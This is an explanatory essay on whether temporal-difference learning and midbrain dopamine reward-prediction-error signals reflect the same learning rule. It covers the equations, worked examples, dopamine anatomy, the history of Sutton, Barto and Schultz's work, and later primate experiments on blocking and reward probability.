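# Dopamine reward prediction errors and temporal-difference learning: did engineers and evolution find the same learning rule?

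## What is temporal-difference learning, and what are dopamine neurons?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which computer scientists worked out in the 1980s, is a method for learning to predict future reward. At each step, an animal or computer program using it predicts how much reward lies ahead. It then compares its previous prediction with the sum of the reward it has just received and its new prediction, and moves the previous prediction towards that sum.

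Dopamine neurons are nerve cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Those in the midbrain, a small region at the top of the brainstem, send fibres to much of the front of the brain. In the 1990s, recordings in monkeys showed that the activity of these cells resembled the error signal at the centre of TD learning, which raised the question of whether engineers and evolution had found the same rule.

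### The problem of delayed reward

Rewards often come long after the events that led to them. A rat that runs into a dead end in a maze has taken a wrong turn somewhere, but nothing at the dead end shows which turn it was. The learner has to work out which earlier events or actions deserve credit for a reward, or blame for its absence. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem.

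Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, describes the problem in a small vocabulary. A state is the learner's description of its present situation, such as "at the first fork" or "two seconds after the tone". A policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. The value of a state is the total future reward that the learner can expect from there, with later rewards usually counting for less. How much less depends on the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps away adds only about 0.35 to the value of the present state. Written out, with r(t) for the reward at time t and E for the average over everything that might happen, value is

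V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three interpretations of the discount factor γ. Animals may care more about food now than about food later. Alternatively, the situation may have a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of ending at each step, so a distant reward is worth less because the learner may never reach it. Finally, γ may be only a tool for reducing noise in learning, with no psychological meaning. This last interpretation fits engineers' habit of training programs with discounting and then scoring them without it.

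The value of a state depends on the policy, meaning how the animal will act once it gets there. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a maze in which a left turn at the first fork leads to a second fork with rewards of 0 and 4, and a right turn leads to one with rewards of 2 and 3. For a rat that turns at random, the left-hand fork is worth 2 and the right-hand fork 2.5. For a rat that has learned to take the better turn at each fork, the left-hand fork is worth 4 and the right-hand fork 3.

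### Learning from surprise

Before asking how a learner could acquire such values it helps to look at a simpler rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. They wanted to explain classical conditioning, in which an animal meets a cue such as a tone, then an outcome such as food, and comes to respond to the cue by itself. Their rule gives each cue a strength V, which measures how well it predicts the outcome. After each trial the strength of every cue that was present changes by

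ΔV = α(R − ΣV)

Here R is the size of the outcome, ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is a reward prediction error (RPE), the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. When the outcome matches what the animal expected, the bracket is zero and the animal learns nothing.

The rule's great success was explaining blocking, the failure to learn about a new cue when another cue already predicts the outcome. In the version Sutton and Barto describe, a tone comes before a puff of air to a rabbit's eye until the rabbit learns to close its inner eyelid at the tone. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone and keeps delivering the same puff. When the light later comes on alone, the rabbit responds very little or not at all. A rabbit trained with the tone and light together from the start does learn about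 the light. So an animal won't necessarily learn about a cue that regularly comes just before an outcome.

The arithmetic is short. Let the puff count as 1. After the first stage the tone has a strength of 1. When the light joins it, the total prediction is 1 + 0 = 1, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and the light stays at 0. In the comparison rabbit both cues start at 0 and share the error, and if they are equally noticeable each ends up near 0.5. (An air puff is hardly a reward, but the rule works the same way for any outcome that the animal learns to expect.)

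A stranger result follows from the same sum. If an animal learns separately that a tone and a light each predict a reward of 1, and then gets both together with a single reward of 1, the prediction is 2 and the error is −1. Both strengths should then fall, even though the animal is still getting rewards. Animals do respond less to each cue after this treatment. Yael Niv, a neuroscientist at Princeton, lists this among the effects that the rule predicted before anyone knew of them (Niv, in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*). That makes it better evidence for learning from error than blocking, which the rule was built to explain.

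The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot assign credit across time. It treats each trial as a single unit, so it makes no distinction between a cue that comes one second before the food and one that comes ten seconds before. It also allows only outcomes, not cues, to drive learning. An experiment in Pavlov's laboratory had already shown that cues can do so too. An assistant trained a dog to salivate to a metronome, then showed it a black square followed by the metronome, without food. After ten such pairings, the dog salivated at the square. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and working for money is a familiar example. R is 0 on the trials that pair the square with the metronome, so the rule gives the square no positive strength and cannot explain the saliva.

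### The temporal-difference rule

TD learning changes what the learner tries to predict. Its target is the value of the present state, meaning all the reward to come, and no longer just the outcome of the trial. At first sight this makes things worse, since the learner would have to wait for the whole future before it could check its prediction. The way out lies in the definition of value. Everything after the first term of the sum is γ times the value of the next state, and so correct values must satisfy

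V(t) = E[r(t) + γV(t+1)]

Mathematicians know this as the Bellman equation. It holds only when the values are right. When they are wrong the two sides differ, and the difference tells the learner which way to move. To compute the average exactly, the learner would need to know the probability of every reward and of every next state, which no animal in a new place knows. TD learning puts in what actually happened on this one occasion and relies on many small corrections to average out the luck. The result is the TD error, δ, and a rule for using it:

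δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

V(t) ← V(t) + αδ(t)

V(t) is the value of the learner's state at time t, and r(t) is the reward it collects there before the next state begins. Sutton and Barto label the same reward R(t+1) because it arrives together with the next state. The TD error is a form of RPE in which the learner receives a reward plus a new prediction.

The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* points out that the TD rule reduces to the Rescorla-Wagner rule when γ is 0, meaning the learner considers only the immediate reward. When γ is above 0, the rule also uses V(t+1), so the learner can correct a prediction before any reward arrives, using only its own next prediction. Moving an earlier prediction towards a later one can improve the earlier one because the later one is closer to the reward. In the simple case where the learner keeps a separate value for each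 state and gets enough experience, the values converge on the correct ones.

### A cue, a delay and a reward

In a simple example, a light comes on, and a reward of 1 arrives after a delay. The learner passes through two states, "cue" and "delay", whose values both start at 0. In this example, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The value before the cue stays at 0 because no earlier moment predicts the cue. The value is 0 again after the reward, when the trial is over.

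Three errors occur in each trial. When the cue comes on, the error is V(cue) − 0. When the cue gives way to the delay, the error is V(delay) − V(cue), and it corrects the value of the cue. When the reward arrives, the error is 1 − V(delay), and it corrects the value of the delay.

| Trial | Error at cue onset | Error from cue to delay | Error at reward | V(cue) afterwards | V(delay) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
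| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward left out after long training | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

On the first trial the reward is unexpected, so the error is 1 and the value of the delay rises to 0.5. The cue's value stays at 0 because the delay that followed it had no value yet. On the second trial the learner moves from a cue worth 0 to a delay worth 0.5, and this increase raises the cue's value to 0.25. The reward is now half expected, so the error there is 0.5. On the third trial the error at the reward falls to 0.25, and for the first time there is an error when the cue appears. With more training the error at the reward disappears and the error occurs only at the cue, which the learner still can't predict. If an earlier signal reliably came before the cue, the error would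 move to that signal.

If the reward is left out, then at the moment it should have come, r(t) is 0, the next value is 0 and V(delay) is 1, so the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Nothing happens in the outside world at that moment, but there is a sharp negative error because the learner had a prediction for that time. Dopamine neurons behave similarly in recordings. Their response moves from the reward to the cue, and their activity dips when the reward fails to come.

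A longer delay needs more states, so the learner has to divide up the wait. The set of states it uses is its state representation. Niv simulates a tone followed two seconds later by a drop of juice, giving every moment after the tone its own state. Over the first ten trials, the error moves gradually back from the juice towards the tone. Niv adds that other representations predict a different path for the error during learning, but the same errors once learning is complete. Modellers call the moment-by-moment scheme the complete serial compound, and few of them believe that a brain keeps time so exactly. Sutton and Barto warn that people often mistake it for part of TD learning, when it is a separate assumption.

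TD learning explains how the black square gains value without being paired with food. When the metronome follows the square, the error is 0 + γV(metronome) − V(square), which is positive although no food comes. The gain should be temporary, since the square predicts a metronome without food. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* cites experiments in which more pairings reversed the response to the equivalent cue, which came to signal that no reward was coming. TD learning can also explain blocking, provided it adds up the values of all the cues present, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does.

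Temporal-difference learning shares some of the older rule's failures. Neither rule changes the value of an absent cue, but animals seem to do so. If a tone and a light together come before food, and afterwards the tone alone comes before food, animals respond less to the light, even though it hasn't appeared in the meantime. Nor can either rule explain why animals are slow to learn about a cue they have already met many times with no consequence. In those earlier meetings, the predicted and actual outcomes were both zero, so there was no error to learn from.

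### Eligibility traces, and learning what to do

In the example, the cue gained no value until the second trial, and with a delay of a hundred steps it would gain none for a hundred trials. Eligibility traces speed this up. Each state gets a trace when the learner visits it, and the trace is multiplied at every step by γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A TD error then changes every state's value in proportion to its remaining trace. If λ is 0.5 in the example, the cue's trace is 0.5 when the reward arrives on the first trial, so the cue gains 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 on that trial. If λ is 1, the cue gains as much as the delay does. If λ is 0, only the latest state's value changes, as in the plain rule above.

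Besides predicting reward, a learner has to choose actions that obtain it. In an actor-critic learner, the critic learns values by the TD rule and the actor holds the policy. Both learn from the same error. Suppose a rat at the first fork of the maze expects 3, turns left, and reaches a fork worth 4. The error is +1, even though no food has appeared, and the actor becomes more likely to turn left there next time. The actor can learn from this error without receiving the reward itself. Niv notes that such a learner is not guaranteed in general to find the best policy. Q-learning, an alternative, has no separate actor. The learner stores a value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value.

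### The dopamine neurons of the midbrain

Both parts of an actor-critic learner need the same number, δ, wherever they store something that may have to change. A brain that worked this way would need cells that could send one signal to a great many places at once, and midbrain dopamine neurons have the right shape to do this.

Most dopamine neurons lie in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), close to the midline, and the substantia nigra, further to the side. Their main target is the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain that receives input from nearly all of the cerebral cortex. In rodents, the VTA mostly supplies the lower, ventral part of the striatum, including the nucleus accumbens, which researchers associate with reward. The substantia nigra supplies the upper, dorsal part, which they associate with habits and movement. According to a review of dopamine in schizophrenia, *Dysregulation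 of Midbrain Dopamine System and the Pathophysiology of Schizophrenia*, primates have the same arrangement of connections, but the cell groups have shifted. Some cells found in a rodent's VTA correspond to cells in the upper layer of a monkey's substantia nigra, so recordings from the same region in mice and monkeys may not come from corresponding cells.

A single dopamine neuron has a very long fibre that branches widely. Matsuda, Furuta and colleagues (2009), in *Single Nigrostriatal Dopaminergic Neurons Form Widely Spread and Highly Dense Axonal Arborizations*, infected cells in the substantia nigra of rats with a virus that made them glow green, and traced the fibres slice by slice. From 42 rats, they obtained eight dopamine neurons whose fibres they could tell apart from all others. The fibre of one neuron, with all its branches, was about 47 centimetres long on average. Earlier tracings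 with weaker stains had found less than a tenth of that length. The branches spread through an average of 2.7 per cent of the volume of the dorsal striatum, with a range of 0.45 to 5.7 per cent, though eight cells is a small sample. The rat's substantia nigra has about 12,000 dopamine neurons, according to *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed*, a paper on why these cells die in Parkinson's disease, so any one spot in the dorsal striatum must lie within the branches of well over a hundred of them.

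The number of contacts, or synapses, that one such cell makes is less certain. *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed* puts it between about 102,000 and 245,000 in the rat, while Sutton and Barto give roughly 500,000. Cells of the VTA make far fewer, about 12,000 to 30,000 by the figures in *Habitual behavior and dopamine cell vulnerability in Parkinson disease*. According to the same paper, humans have about thirty times as many dopamine neurons as rats and a striatum about three hundred times as large, so each human cell has to serve roughly ten times the volume.

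This anatomy suits a broadcast signal, though it doesn't show what the signal is. If dopamine neurons carried a single number, we would expect them to fire more or less alike, but Sutton and Barto acknowledge that different groups of them respond differently. Modellers usually focus on the phasic dopamine response, a burst or dip in activity that lasts a fraction of a second, because only a fast signal could mark an error at a particular moment.

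Medium spiny neurons, the main input and output cells of the striatum, receive the dopamine signal. Their branches are covered in fine spines. A fibre from the cortex touches the tip of a spine, and a dopamine fibre often touches its stem, so the two signals arrive within about a thousandth of a millimetre of each other. If activity in the cortex represents the animal's present situation, or state, and the strength of the synapse represents what the animal has learned about that state, then changing the synapse in proportion to dopamine would amount to the TD update. A popular proposal is that the ventral striatum acts as the critic and the dorsal striatum as the actor, but Sutton and Barto think this is too simple. When experimenters switch off the outer part of a rat's dorsal striatum, the rat loses its habits. When they switch off the inner part, it loses its ability to act with a goal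 in mind, and the basic actor-critic model accounts only for habits.

Medium spiny neurons come in two main types, D1 and D2, named after the dopamine receptor they carry. D1 neurons project mainly to the substantia nigra pars reticulata, which lies next to the dopamine cells and is one of this circuit's output regions. D2 neurons project to the external part of the globus pallidus, which relays signals to the same output regions by a longer route. The tracings in *Morphological diversity of single neurons in molecularly defined cell types* show that, unlike dopamine neurons, each of these cells has one main cluster of axon branches in one target, and neighbouring cells in the striatum project to neighbouring parts of that target. In the usual account, activity in D1 neurons promotes an action and activity in D2 neurons holds it back. Dopamine also has opposite effects on the two types, so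 a burst favours stronger synapses on D1 neurons and a dip favours stronger synapses on D2 neurons. A positive error would then make the animal more inclined to repeat what it has just done, and a negative error less inclined.

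## Was the rule found independently of brain research?

The inventors of TD learning didn't model it on dopamine neurons, because the recordings that showed the neurons' activity resembling the TD error came later. If they had, the resemblance would mean little. But they did borrow from psychologists who studied animals, and the theorists who noticed the resemblance in the 1990s already knew TD learning. So "independent" could mean that the engineers used no dopamine data, that they used no facts about animal learning, or that nobody was looking for a match when it turned up. Only the first is true without much qualification.

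### Checkers and dynamic programming

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a program that learned to play checkers by playing against itself. The program scored each board position by adding up features, such as the program's lead in pieces, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead, scored the positions at the end of each line of play, and worked back to the present, assuming each side would always make its best move. It then adjusted the weights to bring its direct score for a position closer to the score it got by looking ahead. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, calls this the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference (TD) method. Sutton and Barto note in their textbook that Samuel drew no connection to animal learning.

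Samuel's method lacked the TD rule's reward term. If learning only makes successive scores agree, a program can do this by giving every position the same score. Samuel guarded against this by giving the lead in pieces a large weight that the program could not change. The reward term r(t) in the TD error is a better safeguard, because a learner with equal values everywhere would still make an error whenever a reward arrived.

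The mathematics came from Richard Bellman, who studied problems where the best decision now depends on decisions still to come. His method, dynamic programming, starts at the last stage and finds the best choice in every situation that could arise there. It stores the results and uses them to find the best choices one stage earlier, and so on back to the beginning. A planner who knows the rules and the odds can work backwards like this, but a learner meets events in the order they happen. In a 2019 memoir, *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, Barto explains that a learner can get the same effect by going forwards through the sequence many times, moving each prediction towards the one after it.

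Barto was most surprised that Samuel and Bellman, who both did this work in the 1950s, apparently did not know of each other. He and his colleagues have found no reference to either man in the other's writings. Barto thinks the most likely reason is that artificial intelligence researchers had too little contact with control engineers. Few people thought dynamic programming had anything to do with learning, because it ran backwards through time. Paul Werbos, who worked outside artificial intelligence, connected dynamic programming with learning in 1977.

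### A theory of neurons and a model of conditioning

Sutton and Barto started from a theory of the brain, not from checkers or dynamic programming. In 1972 A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, had proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that tries to maximize its own local equivalent of pleasure. In his theory, the connections that made a neuron fire grow stronger when something good follows and weaker when something bad follows. Klopf was applying to single cells much the same principle that the psychologist Edward Thorndike had stated for whole animals in 1911. Thorndike's law of effect says that animals repeat what brings them satisfaction.

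From 1977 the Air Force paid a group at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether Klopf's theory had merit. The group hired Barto as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton, who had just finished a psychology degree at Stanford, joined soon afterwards as a graduate student. Barto recalls in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM) that they had almost complete freedom and had to give the Air Force only reports. They rejected some of Klopf's theory, but were impressed that his learner tries to maximise reward over time, whereas most learning programs of the day needed a teacher to supply the right answer.

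The researchers knew some neuroscience, and one of the three professors in charge was a neurophysiologist. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published the actor-critic learner, which learned to balance a pole, in a paper with "neuronlike adaptive elements" in its title. But Klopf's theory was a conjecture about what neurons might do. In it, each neuron acted to increase its own reward, and no special group of cells broadcast an error to the rest.

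The psychology of conditioning contributed more to the rule itself. In 1981 Sutton and Barto pointed out that the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which psychologists devised to explain effects such as blocking, was nearly the same as a rule that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960 for training simple electronic networks. Both rules change each weight in proportion to the prediction error. In *Learning and Sequential Decision Making* (1990), Barto and colleagues say this parallel led to a fruitful exchange between researchers with very different training. It is also an earlier case of engineers and animal researchers arriving at nearly the same rule, with the engineers publishing theirs twelve years before the psychologists.

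Neither rule could account for the order of events within a trial. Sutton and Barto's 1981 model of conditioning could, because its learning depended on how the prediction changed from moment to moment. They revised the model in 1987 and published a longer treatment in 1990. In the revised version, the animal predicts the discounted sum of all future reward, called value in reinforcement learning.

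These models were built to fit animal behaviour, and they also made predictions about it. In ordinary blocking, a rabbit that has learned about one cue learns little or nothing about a second cue that comes on with it. If the new cue comes on slightly before the old one, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which ignores timing within a trial, still predicts that the rabbit will learn nothing about the new cue. Under the TD rule, the learner makes an error of +1 when it moves from the new cue, worth 0, to the old cue, worth 1, and so gives value to the new cue. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes how E. James Kehoe and colleagues tested this with rabbits in 1987. The rabbits learned about the earlier cue, and their response to the old one weakened.

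### A general method for prediction

Sutton's 1988 paper presented TD learning as a general way to predict outcomes that become clearer over time, not as a theory of animal learning. In one of his examples, a weather forecaster estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. The ordinary method waits until Saturday to correct the week's forecasts, whereas a TD learner uses Tuesday's forecast to raise the one it will make on future days like Monday, before Saturday's weather is known.

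Sutton then showed that the two methods can make the same corrections. If the forecast stays at 75 until it rains on Saturday, Monday's forecast was 50 points too low. Those 50 points are the rise of 25 on Tuesday plus the rise of 25 on Saturday, so a learner that corrects Monday's forecast by every later change makes the same correction as one that waits for the outcome. He proved that this version, with the trace parameter λ set to 1, makes the same total corrections over a sequence as the Widrow-Hoff rule. When λ is below 1, a change in the forecast has less effect on older forecasts, and the results differ from those of any method that compares each prediction with the final outcome.

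A learner can do better by updating from its own predictions than by waiting for the final outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. Long experience has taught a player that a certain position leads to a loss 90 per cent of the time. One day the player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and happens to win. A learner that uses only outcomes rates the new position as excellent, because it has led to a win every time. A TD learner rates it as bad because it led to a bad position, which is much more likely to be right. The argument is about using evidence efficiently and does not depend on animal experiments.

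In the paper Sutton credits Samuel, but Barto recalls that the connection was not fully clear to them at first. He was surprised that Sutton, his student, had improved on a central part of Samuel's famous checkers program. At a conference in 2013 he told a young audience that he had once worried about merely reinventing the wheel, and asked anyone who did reinvent it to call it a wheel. So Sutton and Barto came to the idea through psychology, not from the checkers program, and then found that Samuel had already used it.

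The parts of the finished rule have mixed origins:

| Part of the rule | From conditioning and the theory of animal learning | From mathematics, engineering or games |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in proportion to an error | Rescorla and Wagner (1972), to explain blocking | Widrow and Hoff (1960), to train electronic networks |
| Moving a prediction towards a later prediction | Second-order conditioning, in which a cue can act as a reward | Samuel's checkers program; dynamic programming |
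| Predicting the discounted sum of future reward | Weaker learning when the reward is further away | Dynamic programming |
| Eligibility traces | Learning across a gap between cue and outcome | Sutton's λ and the proofs that go with it |
| Using the same error to improve actions | Thorndike's law of effect | Methods in dynamic programming for improving a policy step by step |

No row in the table depends on dopamine research. The left column mostly lists facts that a learning rule has to explain, and the right column mostly lists methods of calculation. The main exception is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, for which psychologists supplied the formula as well as the facts.

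### What puzzled Schultz's group

The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz began recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys to study their role in movement, not prediction, because people who lose these cells develop Parkinson's disease. *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error* (Gadye, 2021) gives Schultz's account of an experiment in which a rubber band pulled open the door of a small box and the monkey reached in for food. Schultz and his colleagues expected the cells to fire as the arm moved, but almost every cell responded as the door sprang open.

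In *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (1996), Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski reviewed what Schultz's group had found by 1993 and what remained unexplained. The activity of dopamine neurons did not track the monkey's arm movements, and the neurons did not simply respond to food or juice either. Many responded to the reward while the monkey was learning a task, but few did afterwards, when the response had shifted to the light or sound that preceded it. Schultz remembers repeatedly running into the problem of a neuron not responding to a reward when it had responded to one a minute earlier.

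The cells did not respond to every signal of reward, however. In one task, the light that signaled the monkey to move always came exactly one second after an earlier light, and the cells did not respond to it. In another task the wait varied, and the cells responded. The monkey had to move at the second light in both tasks to get its juice, so the cells could not simply be marking signals to act or signs that juice was coming.

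By then Schultz had linked the response to learning and to unpredicted rewards, and in 1994 he and Jacques Mirenowicz published a paper on the importance of unpredictability. But he told Gadye that "we didn't have the right concept for it." The Cambridge psychologist Tony Dickinson pointed him to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which explains why the neurons don't respond to a predicted reward, since the error is then zero. It doesn't explain the burst at the cue, because in that rule only outcomes can produce an error, and a light is not an outcome. The missing idea, which people working on TD learning already had, was that a change in prediction counts as an error too. This also explains the result with the two lights, because a light that always comes one second after another gives the animal no new information.

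### The theorists who recognised the signal

Peter Dayan, a mathematician by training, was one of them. In 1994 he and the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski published a proof that TD learning converges on the right values. The two were also working with the neuroscientist Read Montague on how a brain might carry out such learning. The three had presented a first version of their idea with Steven Quartz in a conference abstract in 1992, the same year Schultz's group published important recordings from monkeys during learning.

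In their 1995 conference paper *Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Sejnowski, Dayan and Montague started from general principles before turning to neurons. They listed what a brain would need to use a prediction error. Some cells would have to receive information about the actual reward and the current prediction. The output of these cells would have to be able to change the connections that store the predictions, and it would have to reach enough of the brain for different senses to be useful as predictors. They noted that several systems of widely branching fibres meet these requirements, and that invertebrates have similar ones. After setting out the TD equations, they argued that if the brain uses this mathematics, there may be neurons that compute the error. They added that researchers had recently found such neurons in the VTA.

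Dayan remembers it the same way. He told Gadye that Schultz's data were "perfect" and that the activity was exactly what the theory led him to expect. Gadye writes that he was already looking for such a signal, though that is the reporter's description, not Dayan's. The 1995 paper doesn't show whether the list of requirements came before the recordings, because its authors had already read them. Still, TD learning was published before the recordings were, and Dayan had worked on its proofs.

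The equation needed extra assumptions to fit the neurons' activity. A cell cannot fire fewer than zero times, so Montague and colleagues assumed a steady background rate and treated a dip below it as a negative error. They also assumed that the brain tracks the time since a cue, with a separate adjustable weight for each moment. Without tracking time, the model could not explain why activity drops at the moment a missing reward was due. Sejnowski and colleagues described how the brain tracks time as an open research problem. These assumptions were reasonable, but the theorists already had the recordings when they made them.

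James Houk, James Adams and Barto published a similar proposal in 1995. They began with the circuits of the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, and looked for the parts of an actor-critic learner in them. They proposed that scattered patches of the striatum act as the critic and send predictions to the dopamine neurons, while the tissue around the patches acts as the actor. The dopamine neurons combine the predictions with information about actual reward and send back something like a TD error. This proposal was only partly independent of the one from Dayan's group. Houk, Adams and Barto argued from anatomy, whereas Dayan's group had argued mainly from the signal, but Barto had helped to develop TD learning, so both groups were comparing the brain with a theory that at least one member knew thoroughly.

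In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague presented the recordings and the theory together in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, published in *Science*. Schultz credits Dayan with helping the group see that there are two events to explain, "the reward, and the prediction."

### How independent were the two discoveries?

The historical evidence strongly suggests that the engineers developed the rule without dopamine data. Barto, who took part in the work, recalled decades later that researchers developed the theory in "total absence of any knowledge" about how dopamine neurons behave. Such a late recollection is not the best evidence, but the dates support it. Sutton published his general account in 1988, seven years after the first conditioning model, and the experiments that theorists matched to the TD error appeared from 1990 onwards. Researchers had already linked dopamine to reward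 in the early 1980s, but an engineer who knew this would not have learned from it about an error that moves from the reward to the cue.

The rule was not found independently of research on animal learning. Barto says in Communications of the ACM that the basic ideas of reinforcement learning derive from psychologists' theories of conditioning, and the conditioning models of 1981 to 1990 support his account. This weakens the case for two separate discoveries, because brains produce behaviour. If dopamine neurons help rabbits and dogs learn from errors, then a rule built to fit how those animals learn already contains indirect information about dopamine neurons. This may explain some of the resemblance that Dayan saw in the 1990s.

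Conditioning data probably don't account for all of the match between TD learning and dopamine recordings. Behaviour shows what an animal learns but not how its brain learns it, and psychologists had rival accounts. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that a surprising outcome, good or bad, makes an animal pay more attention to the cues that came before it. A brain that followed their rule would need a signal for the size of a surprise but not for its direction. The conditioning data gave no reason to expect a single error, with a plus or minus sign, in one small population of cells at particular moments in a trial. Samuel and Bellman had also each found a way to correct an estimate using a later one, apparently without drawing on facts about animals, and a version of TD learning might well have come from their work. But the version that theorists applied to the brain in the 1990s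 was Sutton and Barto's, which drew on conditioning research.

Schultz was looking for movement signals, not a match with TD learning, and found something he could not explain. He had not chosen his tasks to suit TD learning, so the recordings up to 1993 are unusually clean evidence. The theorists were probably looking for a match, since they had the equation and knew roughly what kind of cell they wanted. Several systems of branching fibres met their requirements, and people with a pattern in mind tend to notice the system that fits it. This is common and legitimate, but it makes the match less surprising. The theorists had also adjusted the details of their model to existing recordings. Predicting the results of new experiments would be a harder test.

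## Do dopamine neurons fire the way the rule predicts?

Dopamine neurons broadly fire the way temporal-difference (TD) learning predicts. In monkeys, rats and mice that have learned that a cue predicts a reward, the neurons typically fire a burst at the cue, respond little or not at all to the expected reward, and fire less than usual when the reward is missing. But several of the best-known experiments tested only predictions that TD learning shares with the older Rescorla-Wagner rule. The case for TD learning in particular rests on the burst at the cue and on what happens between the cue and the reward, where the results are harder to interpret.

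### A burst, a shift and a dip

The classic account, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), reviewed recordings that Schultz's laboratory had made from single neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

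The article reports that the responses occurred in 55 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons, but it doesn't give the number of cells. The neurons fired in the same way for a piece of apple as for juice, but not for a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth. They also fired the first few times the monkey encountered a new object, which the basic TD rule does not predict.

Schultz and colleagues also mention a test in which the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual. Late juice produced a dip in firing at the usual time and then a burst when the juice arrived. Early juice produced a burst, with no dip afterwards. In these small samples, nine of 14 neurons dipped when the juice was late, and six of eight showed the early pattern.

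Schultz and colleagues count this as a success for their model, but the missing dip is a problem for its simplest version. In that version, the cue starts a fixed sequence of moments, each with its own value, and the sequence continues whatever happens. If juice worth 1 comes early, the later moments still have a value of 1, so when the usual time passes without juice, the error should be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A modeller can remove this error by assuming that the juice ends the wait and puts the animal in a new state worth 0. But then the error at the early juice is 1 + 0 − V, where V is the value of the moment when the juice arrives. Half a second before the usual time, V is already close to 1, so the burst should almost disappear. To get both the burst and the missing dip, the modeller needs further assumptions about how the brain keeps track of time.

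### Blocking

*Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) used blocking to rule out the possibility that a neuron comes to fire at a cue simply because juice has often followed it. Two macaque monkeys first learned that juice followed picture A but not picture B. They then saw A together with a new picture, X, and B together with another new picture, Y, and received juice after both pairs. X and Y were paired with juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only after B and Y, because A already predicted it.

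Finally they showed X and Y alone, without juice. The monkeys licked the spout for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 after X, so learning about X had been blocked. Of the 85 dopamine neurons tested, 39 responded to Y and not to X, 16 responded to both, 30 responded to neither, and none responded only to X. The rule doesn't easily explain the 16 that responded to both. But 13 of them had also responded to B before juice had ever followed it, so Waelti and colleagues suspect that these 13 were reacting to a resemblance between the pictures.

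The responses at the time of the juice also fit the rule. In the early trials with paired pictures, 19 of 38 neurons fired at the surprising juice after B and Y, and only nine fired at the expected juice after A and X. When the experimenters showed Y alone and gave no juice, 30 of the 85 neurons reduced their firing at the time it was due, but only one did so after X.

This result is also evidence that the neurons don't carry the signal that Pearce and Hall's theory needs. That signal would rise with any surprise, good or bad, but these neurons fired more when juice came unexpectedly and less when it was unexpectedly missing. But the experiment doesn't favour TD learning over the Rescorla-Wagner rule, because the two pictures in each pair appeared together and both rules predict blocking in that case.

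### Reward as a matter of degree

An error signal should also vary in size. Suppose a cue is followed by juice worth 1 with probability p. After training, the cue is worth p, so the error should be p at the cue, 1 − p if the juice comes, and −p if it does not.

Schultz's laboratory tested this in a 2003 study of 188 neurons in two monkeys. Each of five pictures signalled a different probability of juice (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent), and any juice came two seconds after the picture appeared. The burst at the juice shrank as juice became more likely, and the burst at the picture grew. The dip in firing when juice failed to come also tended to deepen, but the researchers had only a few points to compare, so the trend could have been chance. After thousands of trials the neurons still fired at juice that came only some of the time. The rule predicts this, because no amount of training makes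 such juice fully predictable.

The burst at the cue also grows with the amount of juice on offer. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010), a review, dopamine neurons respond the same way to a small chance of a large reward and a large chance of a small one when the average reward is the same. A signal based on value should behave this way, since value is an average.

In the 2003 experiment, some neurons also fired in a way that the TD rule does not obviously predict. After the picture that meant a 50 per cent chance of juice, 29 per cent of the neurons fired faster as the outcome approached, compared with 9 per cent when juice was certain. The researchers interpreted this slow rise as a separate signal of uncertainty, which is greatest at 50 per cent.

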